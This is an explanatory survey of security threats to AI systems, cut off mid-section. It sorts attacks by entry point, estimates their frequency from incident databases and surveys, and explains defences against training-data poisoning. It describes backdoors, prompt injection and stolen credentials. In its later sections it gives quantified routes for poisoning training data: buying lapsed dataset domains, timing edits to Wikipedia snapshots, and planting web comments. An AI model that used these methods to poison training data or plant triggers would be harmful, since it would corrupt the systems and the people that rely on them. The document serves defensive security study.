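# Attacks on AI data pipelines and infrastructure compared with attacks on trained models

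## What can be attacked in an AI system, and how to sort the attacks

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a trained model and a large amount of ordinary software around it. To make the model, a developer collects example data, people label some of it, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model. An attacker can interfere while the developer is making the model, break into the machines and accounts through which it runs, or attack the finished model by choosing its inputs and collecting its outputs.

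Ordinary cybersecurity deals with servers, passwords and software flaws. Adversarial machine learning, a younger field, deals with attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, but their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers only the second. Defenders have to worry about both. Either kind of attack can leak secrets, change the model's behaviour, stop the service, or let somebody steal the service by running it at the owner's expense.

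### One assistant, from data to answer

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It downloads a language model trained and released by another organisation, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own material, and puts it behind a chat window. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides systems like this into data acquisition, training, inference (running the finished model) and the infrastructure that all three share. The walkthrough below uses the same division but treats labelling and storage separately, because different people usually handle them.

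The company starts by gathering old support tickets, product manuals and posts from a public user forum. Anyone who can open a ticket or post on the forum can add text to this data. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want the assistant to get worse at everything, give one wrong answer about one product, or carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what the pages contain. The collection software is vulnerable too. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule can alter the make-up of a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code.

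Next the company pays people to write good answers and to judge which of several draft answers is better. Developers use these judgments, called preference data, to train a model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. An attacker can tamper with this work through a person or firm involved in it. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, includes the case of an attacker who changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces. Such attacks can change a model's behaviour substantially. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on poisoned human feedback in which a single word or phrase becomes a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

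The training pipeline is the series of steps that collect, filter and label data and turn it into a trained model. An intruder who can edit the code for those steps can do much of what a data poisoner does without changing the data. The company will have written very little of that code itself. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, covering data, training and serving, and found that it pulls in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim by corrupting something the victim obtains from others, such as a package, a dataset or a model. The base model is an obvious target. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that a downloaded model may have been poisoned during training or may contain ordinary malware.

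The finished weights then go into storage, where anyone with read access can copy them and run the assistant elsewhere. Anyone with write access can swap the file, which changes the assistant's behaviour, or delete it, which stops the service. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that inspecting weights does not reveal how the model behaves, whereas an engineer can read a program's source code and work out what it does. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) will expose a swap made after the company recorded the hash. It cannot show whether the training was done honestly, because repeating the run does not give the same file bit for bit. This is why there is interest in provenance, a checkable record of where data, software or a model came from and what people did to it. Engineers also often compress a model by rounding its weights to save memory. Smith and Ingram cite research in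 which the rounding itself triggers the malicious behaviour, so a test of the unrounded model could miss it.

To serve customers, the company needs deployment infrastructure, which consists of the software, servers, accounts and keys that people use to run and reach the model. This may include an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to several AI models and holds the keys for all of them. A credential is a key, password or token that gives access to a system. An attacker with the right credential can run the model on the company's bill, read customers' conversations, or shut the assistant down. A flaw in the serving software may allow the same. Known flaws are recorded in a public list, where each entry is called a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A CVE records a flaw, not an attack, so the number of CVEs does not show how many incidents have occurred.

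Finally a customer types a question. Retrieval software looks up relevant help pages and pastes them in beside it. Cesarano and Monperrus keep these documents apart from training data, since they supply context to a running model, leave its weights alone, and can change on any day of the week. An attacker at this stage often needs no break-in at all:

- The customer can try a jailbreak.
- Someone who can edit a page that the assistant retrieves can hide instructions in it, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. This is prompt injection.
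- If the assistant also judges photographs of damaged goods, a customer can alter a picture so that the model misjudges it. The picture is an adversarial example, and using it is evasion.
- A rival can collect answers in large numbers and train its own model on them without permission, which is a distillation attack. Other patterns of questioning can reveal whether a given record was in the training data.
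- Anyone can send floods of requests, or a few that are very expensive to answer, until the service slows or the bill hurts.

The company also logs conversations and customers' ratings, and companies commonly use such logs for fine-tuning. A customer who can only chat may therefore be able to influence the next version's training data.

### The sorting rule

It helps defenders to classify an attack by where the attacker gets in and to record separately what it harms. The entry point determines who could have stopped the attack and with what tools, while the harm determines how much the attack matters and what recovery will involve.

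Suppose a competitor obtains a working copy of a company's AI assistant. If the competitor copied the weights from a server, the company needs tighter control over who can read them. If it trained its own model on the assistant's answers, those controls would not have helped, and the company should have been monitoring its query traffic. Sorting attacks by harm alone would label both cases "model theft" and could easily lead someone to choose the wrong defence.

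Earlier work has also used two columns. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) includes a grid, adapted from Biggio and Roli, that crosses what the attacker controls (training data or test data) with what suffers (integrity, availability or confidentiality). The grid has no row for servers, keys or software packages. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, comes closer. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes AVID's two parallel views: an "effect" view for auditors and a "lifecycle" view for developers, who need to know the stage at which a risk arises.

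Another reason to keep entry and harm apart is that academic work on AI security has tended to pair a harm with one ingenious route to it, such as wrong predictions with mathematically computed inputs. Smith and Ingram argue that an intruder with access to the machines can cause the same harms, often more practically. But the intruder needs that access first, and at a company with well-kept servers and a public chat window, the chat window may be the easier target.

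The rule needs two clarifications if people are to apply it consistently. First, when an attack has several steps, the entry is the first point at which the attacker crossed into the defender's system, and later steps go in the notes. Second, the classification depends on whose system is being defended. If somebody poisons web pages that the base model's developer scrapes, the developer has been attacked through training data, while a company that downloads the resulting model has been attacked through a downloaded model. Screening its own forum posts would not have protected that company.

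### Four cases that strain the rule

A backdoor can enter through poisoned training documents, but it is stored in the model's weights, and the documents may be gone by the time anyone notices. Under the rule it still belongs with training data, where a filter might have caught it, and the harm is changed behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and run-time inputs, because the trigger has to be present once for the model to learn it and again to activate the backdoor. The entry point is training data because the planting comes first, but the second step gives the defender another chance to catch the attack, by watching live inputs for triggers. If the attacker plants the backdoor by editing training code, or publishes a model that already contains one, the entry point is the code or the download,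 even though the assistant misbehaves in the same way.

A model file can carry ordinary malware. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can run commands when a program loads the file, and an attacker can add their own. The model may still answer questions normally while the malware copies passwords off the machine, so testing its answers will not find the malware. The attack enters through the downloaded model, and the harm is whatever the malware does. A poisoned model can arrive the same way but needs a different check, because a scan for code will not find bad weights. In July 2026, MITRE added a case that falls between these two, in which an attacker tampers with the template that some model files include for assembling the text sent to the model. The altered template can insert hidden instructions without changing the weights or exploiting a software flaw.

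Prompt injection belongs with attacks on the inputs to a deployed model. It arrives as data, as poisoning does, but it acts after training, and for a simple assistant the attack ends when someone deletes the page that contains the planted text. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions in one channel, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The harm ranges from a wrong answer to a leaked conversation. If an attacker first steals an employee's password and then edits the help pages, the attack begins in the infrastructure and the injection is the second step. If the company later fine-tunes on logs that contain the planted text, that text also becomes training data, and the record should show it.

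An attacker with stolen keys can run a model on the company's account even if the model's data is clean, its weights are intact, and it refuses what it should. The entry point is the deployment infrastructure, and the harm is stolen service, plus lost secrecy if the key opens the logs. Making the model more robust would not prevent this. MITRE notes that stolen credentials may also give write access to models and data in development or production. The attacker might then alter the weights, but the entry point would still be the credential.

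### How NIST and MITRE divide the ground

Vassilev and colleagues describe each attack along five dimensions: the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, which ranges from "white-box" (full knowledge of the model) to "black-box" (little or none). They index attacks mainly by goal, under availability, integrity and privacy, with a fourth heading for generative systems, misuse, which covers attempts to get round restrictions on what the system will produce. Prompt injection can serve any of these goals, so it appears under all four headings. A fifth heading, supply-chain attacks, names a route rather than a goal. This overlap is acceptable in a survey of techniques, but because one incident can fall under several headings, the index is a poor basis for counting incidents or setting budgets.

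The dimension nearest to the sorting rule is capability. "Resource control", for example, means the ability to modify documents that a generative model will read at run time. But attackers can get the same capability from quite different places. "Model control" covers both someone who downloads openly released weights and someone who uses a public fine-tuning service. Attacks on the platforms that host AI systems are left to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

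MITRE does include them in *ATLAS*, which it modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, each a goal of the attacker, from Reconnaissance to Impact. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a particular model), are specific to AI. Because techniques are sorted by goal, poisoning training data comes under Persistence, as a way of keeping a foothold.

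| Case | Entry under the rule | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned documents | Training data | Backdoor poisoning, under integrity; for generative systems also under privacy | Persistence |
| Malware in a model file | Downloaded model | No class of its own; malicious code from a model's supplier gets a mention under model poisoning | AI Attack Staging and Persistence |
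| Instructions hidden in a help page | Inputs to the deployed model | Indirect prompt injection, under availability, integrity and privacy | Execution |
| Stolen key | Deployment infrastructure | Outside its scope | Initial Access |

A reader can often find the entry point in an *ATLAS* case study under Initial Access. However, MITRE's example of a distillation attack has no such step, because the attackers reached the model through accounts they had opened under false pretences. The sequence goes from Resource Development to AI Model Access and on to Exfiltration.

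The categories also change over time. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has switched to monthly releases, widened its coverage of language models and agents (AI systems that take actions with little human oversight), and added a filter for each technique's maturity (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized). An incident record that uses an *ATLAS* category should therefore also name the release.

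## Estimating how common each kind of attack is

After sorting attacks by entry point, a defender needs to find out how often each kind happens. No complete record exists. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems go unreported and that others come to light only after a system is in use, so any estimate has to start from a partial source. The four steps in making one are to choose what to count, choose a source that counts it, correct the count for labelling errors, and write down which attacks the source would miss.

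### Choosing what to count, and where

Figures about "attacks on AI" may count different things, and the choice of what to count can change the total a millionfold. In July 2026 the security company Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, a trick called text salting that gets messages past both traditional and AI-based filters. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the whole campaign as one record, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). The campaign therefore counts as more than a million attempts or as one incident, and neither figure measures how many people gave away a password.

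Publicity distorts counts in the other direction, because counting reports gives extra weight to incidents that the press found interesting. By March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database (a volunteer-run collection of harms involving AI) held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents.

| What one counts | Usual source | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A defender's own logs, security vendors' traffic | Attacks that the filter does not recognise, and whether any attempt worked |
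| Successful attacks | Incident databases, published investigations | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Victims | Surveys, breach notices | Victims who do not know, or who were not asked |
| Known flaws | CVE and similar lists | Whether anyone exploited the flaw, and weaknesses that belong to no single product |
| Research papers | Conference proceedings | Whether anyone outside a laboratory has tried the attack |

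Ideally, a defender would know the number of successful attacks per system per year. No public source gives this rate, partly because nobody knows how many AI systems exist. Counts of servers exposed to the internet, or of malicious files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are useful, but they measure opportunities for attack, not how often attacks succeed.

### The OWASP check of expert opinion against records

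OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the expert vote behind the latest edition with public records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead the project, but the analysis is their own and they call it exploratory.

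Of the 7,714 records gathered, 6,639 ended up with a usable label. Three language models classified each record by vote under one of 20 risks, or none. For comparison, about 29 expert practitioners scored the same risks for importance.

Most of the records that Lambros and Wilson call incidents are flaws rather than attacks. Of the 6,639 labelled records, 6,297 (95%) came from three vulnerability databases: the CVE list, GitHub's security advisories and OSV. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, which collects news of harms and controversies involving AI, and many of these concern matters such as discriminatory algorithms rather than attacks. Over a third of the labelled records (2,394) fell outside all 20 risks, largely because the keyword search picked up anything that mentioned AI.

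The two rankings disagreed most about five risks. The brackets give the range that holds 90% of the plausible ranks.

| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false entries in an agent's stored notes) | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploiting the interfaces through which agents call tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
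| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Using language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.20, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. The main agreement near the top of the rankings was on sensitive information disclosure, which ranked between about 1 and 6 in the records.

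Prompt injection is the attack that experts fear most, but it ranks twelfth in records that are mostly of software flaws. A vulnerability database gets one entry when somebody finds a flaw in a product, however many times attackers use it, and it may get none for a weakness that all language models share. The low rank is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is rare. Lambros and Wilson suggest another reason for the rank, which is that deployed systems defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful exploits reach the public record. That would be a good explanation if the records were mostly of exploits, but since they aren't, the way flaws are recorded seems a likelier one.

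The records give only a shaky rank for data and model poisoning, because Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many such cases their labelling had missed. Their combined ranking gives the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the records one quarter for most risks, but they ranked poisoning and two other risks by the vote alone. Poisoning ended up in the group just below the top two. That position reflects the opinion of about 29 people and does not measure how often poisoning happens.

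### Correcting a count for labelling errors

Two error rates matter here. Precision is the share of records under a label that belong there. Recall is the share of the records that belong there which actually received the label. Multiplying the labelled count by precision gives the number of genuine cases the labelling found. Those are only a fraction (the recall) of the genuine cases in the collection, so:

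**true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall**

Lambros and Wilson measured a precision of 93% for prompt injection, but only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that retrieval software searches. If each label covered 400 records and recall were 80% for both, the corrected counts would be 400 × 0.93 ÷ 0.80 = 465 for prompt injection and 400 × 0.13 ÷ 0.80 = 65 for vector stores.

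Uncertainty about the error rates widens the gap between good and bad measurements. If precision for prompt injection is between 90% and 95% and recall is between 75% and 85%, the true count is between about 424 and 507. If precision for vector stores is between 5% and 25% and recall is between 10% and 80%, the true count could be anywhere from 25 to 1,000, which is too wide a range for ranking the category.

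Low precision lowers a category's corrected count. Lambros and Wilson write at one point that low-precision categories get large upward corrections, but their later explanation contradicts this: a category with 30% precision looks more common than it is because most of its records belong elsewhere. A corrected count exceeds the labelled count only when recall is lower than precision. Their full statistical model is more elaborate than this formula and includes the uncertainty in the ranks, which is why many of the ranks span ten places or more.

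Recall strongly affected the estimates where data was scarce. For 16 of the 20 risks, there was no direct measurement of recall among the AIAAIC records, so it was assumed to be about 1%. Precision for those records was assumed to be around 50%. Together, these two guesses multiply a count by fifty in the simple formula.

The answer key is also less independent of the models than it looks. One reviewer, Lambros or Wilson's project author, judged all 1,200 records, first without seeing the models' votes and then after seeing them. The blind judgment differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, or on about 900 records, but the final judgment overruled the consensus on only 553. So the reviewer seems to have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases or more, though some of those changes were probably right. Lambros and Wilson also found that four newer labelling runs did not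 improve on the original ordering, which supports the choice of labelling model but doesn't show whether the experts were right.

A company can measure both error rates on its own logs. Say a filter flags 200 of 50,000 conversations as attempted prompt injection. Staff check 50 of the flagged conversations and find that 40 are real attempts, so precision is 80% and the filter caught about 160 attempts. They then read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find two attempts, which suggests the filter missed about 100 in all. That gives an estimated total of 260 attempts and a recall of 62%. But an estimate based on two missed attempts is imprecise, and the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 360. Recall nearly always takes more work to measure than precision, because staff have to read many conversations that contain no attack.

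Even a perfect correction can only account for attacks recorded in the logs or the database. Estimates need a separate allowance for unrecorded attacks, and for most kinds of attack nobody has measured how large it should be.

### Known flaws, by layer

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro counted flaws across the whole AI stack. They searched 330,239 CVEs with a keyword filter, checked the results with a language model, and identified 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 that affect AI systems. One CVE can fall into several categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

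| Category | CVEs, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors and other AI hardware, with their drivers | 3,127 | 51.4% | +21.6% |
| Machine learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | +52.2% |
| Language model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | +80.4% |
| "AI model security" | 876 | 14.4% | +76.1% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | −11.4% |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% | +255.4% |
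| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | +100% |
| Servers that connect agents to tools (MCP) | 102 | 1.7% | None in 2024, 95 in 2025 |

The "data pipelines" category covers the software that takes in and prepares data, and "AI model security" covers the software that serves and validates models. Neither would include a poisoned forum post or a jailbreak that works because of how a model was trained, so comparing the two categories doesn't show that pipelines and models are about equally exposed.

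CVE counts also depend heavily on who is looking for vulnerabilities. AI-related entries jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google auditing one framework, TensorFlow. They expect another rise because the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025. Yet they read the recent growth in application flaws as a sign that attackers are turning to AI systems as these enter production. That may be true, but researchers are turning to these systems too, and we can't tell from CVE counts how much of the growth is due to each group.

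The growth rate is more useful. The number of disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities (CVEs) rose 34.6% in 2025, compared with 17.9% for all CVEs, so a team that runs AI software should expect more patching.

### Case collections that mix attacks with experiments

MITRE's *ATLAS* contains case studies of both real incidents and exercises, in which researchers or a hired team attacked a system to see whether they could. Both are useful for learning how an attack works. Only the incidents provide any evidence of how common attacks are, and even they are limited to cases that somebody chose to submit and MITRE chose to publish.

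Researchers who draw on *ATLAS* often blur the distinction further. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed what they called 89 real-world attack scenarios, although their breakdown adds up to 88: 15 from *ATLAS*, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research literature. In a successor study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), who included Tidjon and Khomh, assembled 93 threats: 26 from *ATLAS*, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the literature. The incident database had grown a great deal in the meantime, but its contribution fell by four-fifths. Percentages computed from either collection mostly reflect how the researchers selected their material.

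Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks, credited to an *ATLAS* dataset, in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. But 500 is about nineteen times the number of cases that Foundjem and colleagues took from *ATLAS*, so the split is not safe to use until somebody traces where the other records came from.

Even a record labeled "incident" may not describe a confirmed attack. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a third-party copy of a case record, has that label and describes adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. Researchers who examined similar logs by hand were much less sure what they had found, as the dispute over gradients below shows.

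### Asking practitioners

Surveys can reach attacks that never made the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and their descriptions broke down as follows:

- Five described attacks on machine learning itself.
- Six described data breaches.
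- Four described ordinary security incidents, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine left the description blank or too vague to classify.

Three of the five machine learning cases were evasion. In one, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. The description of one was vague. In the other, staff at a partner firm, afraid that automation would take their jobs, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

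Five in 139 is 3.6%. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 8%, and it was not random because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Three evasions and two poisonings are too few to show which kind of attack is more common. The survey does show that poisoning by insiders at a supplier had happened by 2022, which few people would have learned from a public database.

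*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. Outsiders could query the model in 39.5% of cases, but only 6.6% of respondents said their training data was publicly accessible. Based on direct access alone, attackers had far more opportunities to target a deployed model's inputs than its training data.

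Attackers can also gain access indirectly, which narrows that gap. Among respondents who kept their final training data closed, only 47.1% also used no data from public sources. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, so an attacker could have reached them through the model's supplier. These figures are better treated as historical than current, because they predate much of the spread of AI agents and the survey excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT.

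In the same survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 in a way that suggested people were guessing, so the researchers discarded the question, even though it would have helped most in interpreting the others.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the best-known argument about what attackers actually do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers get what they want by easier means than computing gradients. Many academic attacks use gradients to work out how to change each part of an input to shift the model's output most.

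One group of researchers began with the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then went through the logs of a commercial phishing detector for July 2022. It had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain, and two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had used simple tricks like blurring or cropping a company's logo, restyling its name, or leaving the logo out. Phishers have used some of these techniques for decades.

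The economic explanation is that an attacker will not pay for a sophisticated method when a crude one works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a public discussion that computing the adversarial change is cheap, and that the expense is in building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Real systems also have several layers. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, suspicious accounts and unusual activity before the content classifier matters, and usually cannot tell which layer blocked them.

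Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning security from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested attacks or defences on images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real systems. A count of papers therefore shows what researchers find interesting or convenient to study. Those preferences may also explain why Tidjon and Khomh found image-recognition networks among the most attacked models.

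The phishing study looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any adversarial example good enough to make the detector confident and wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim proof. They say that it is extremely hard to tell a computed change from an educated guess, and in the slides for a 2023 talk they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Newer work has not settled the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on the earlier paper rather than on new observations.

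The paper gives no reason to think that attacks on trained models are rare, although its title could be misread that way. The blurred logos were attacks on a trained model through its inputs, and some of them worked, so the paper is evidence that crude evasion was common in at least one business. Prompt injection is another simple attack on trained models, since someone can attempt it by writing a sentence. The cost argument may also be weakening. The OECD record on text salting describes attackers using language models to scale up their campaigns, and if such tools also cut the cost of engineering, methods that were too expensive in 2022 may become worthwhile.

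### Attacks that nobody notices

The strongest objection to these low counts is that poisoning may go unnoticed. A successfully poisoned model works normally almost all the time, and the victim may mistake its rare failures for ordinary errors. Stealing a key to run a model on the victim's account produces a bill, so this kind of attack is much more likely to be recorded in a database, even if both are equally common.

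Whether poisoning or theft of keys is more common depends on what share of poisonings victims notice, which nobody has measured. Suppose, hypothetically, that the public record holds two poisonings and twenty cases of stolen keys, and that victims report one in five of the attacks they notice. If they notice 90% of key thefts, there were about 111 thefts. If they notice half of all poisonings, there were 20 poisonings, but if they notice only 2%, there were 500.

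Gaps in recordkeeping and reporting make estimation harder. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, a period that may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually. They also found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

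However, the objection shows only that poisoning could be common. If we don't know how often poisoning is noticed, its true rate could be almost anything, including close to zero. An attacker also has to trigger a backdoor to profit from it, which risks discovery. And people can mistake an accident for poisoning. One respondent to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described a case that looked rather like poisoning, in which an over-represented family of malware had made a model worse, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

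A defender can at least measure how often its own screeners notice poisoned documents. Staff can add harmless marked documents to a test copy of the training data, without telling the screeners, and count how many they catch. If they catch three out of sixty, finding no poisoning last year is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are safest within one source, where the unit and method stay the same. For instance, Lambros and Wilson's records support ranking sensitive information disclosure above persistent memory poisoning, because the two ranges of plausible ranks barely overlap. The records do not show that disclosure is more common in the world, because memory poisoning is newer and has had less time to generate records. The ranking also does not show which entry points attackers used, since "sensitive information disclosure" names a harm that an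 attacker might cause with either a stolen key or a cleverly worded question.

There is reasonable support for the broader claim that ordinary security failures play a large part in documented cases. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) could assemble only 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones they collected, and found that many stemmed from neglect of established security and privacy practice. In the 2022 survey, data breaches and ordinary incidents together outnumbered attacks on machine learning by ten to five. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to attacks optimised against a model. But they cite Apruzzese and Grosse for this, and Grosse is one of the paper's lead authors, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

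None of these sources gives a usable ratio between poisoning, stolen credentials and prompt injection. Dividing a CVE count by an incident count, or a survey percentage by a share of *ATLAS* cases, produces a meaningless number. An organisation's own logs are usually a better guide than any public total to attempts on its inputs and misuse of its keys. Estimates of poisoning should be given as a wide range, together with the rate at which poisoning is noticed, so that whoever sets the budget sees both.

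## Keeping poisoned documents out of training data

Nobody knows how often poisoning happens, but researchers have measured fairly well what a successful attack requires. A planted document has to be on a page that somebody collects, get through the cleaning software, and change the model in a way that lasts through any later training. A defender can try to stop the attack at several points, and the defences differ greatly in the resources they need and how strong a guarantee they provide.

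### How a planted document changes a model

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Other programs extract the readable text from each page, drop pages that look like spam or are in the wrong language, and remove duplicates. The training program processes the remaining text in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the model gives that text a higher probability. It does this whether the text is true or false. If enough documents follow a phrase with a certain kind of text, the model will learn to do the same.

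The developer then post-trains the pretrained model on example conversations and preference data to turn it into an assistant. An attacker who can only post on the web usually has no access to this stage, so the attack depends on the effect of the planted documents lasting through it.

The number of documents an attacker needs depends on the aim. To make a model worse at everything, the attacker has to outweigh a great deal of good data, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that large models cope well with random noise. The developer's routine tests would probably show the damage as well. To spread a falsehood, the planted documents only have to compete with the rest of the web on one subject, though anyone who asks about that subject may notice the wrong answer. A backdoor avoids both competing data and detection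 if its trigger is a string that appears nowhere else, because no clean document teaches the model a different response to the trigger and no ordinary test contains it.

### Getting into the dataset

Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could get chosen material into a real dataset without guessing which pages a crawler would visit. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, so someone who buys lapsed domains on the list can replace the pictures that later users download. In 2023, a buyer could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list several hundred million images, for $60. COYO-700M was vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

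An attack like this only affects people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the picture they had chosen in 60% of attempts. They got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90% of attempts.

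Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different approach, because volunteers revert most vandalism quickly. But datasets use the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the program copied it. The program copies articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. About a third of reversions take longer than an hour. From this, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. Across other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

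Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern training set, and most of the rest comes from ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at whether an attacker could get in through the comment sections on those sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many text datasets draw on, and replaced existing comments with their own text in local copies of the pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters. The chance that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment into the training data is therefore:

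**0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%**

An attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 through (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), and automated spam could easily post that many. An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 of them, but most of those pages have no comment section and could be skipped.

The real number could be much higher. Common Crawl had already visited every page in the sample, so the estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler never visits a page. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on live sites, so they could not measure how many comments a spam filter would have blocked. They tested only one set of cleaning rules, those of the open dataset Dolma 3.

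### What 250 documents can do

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study tested whether the absolute number of documents matters more.

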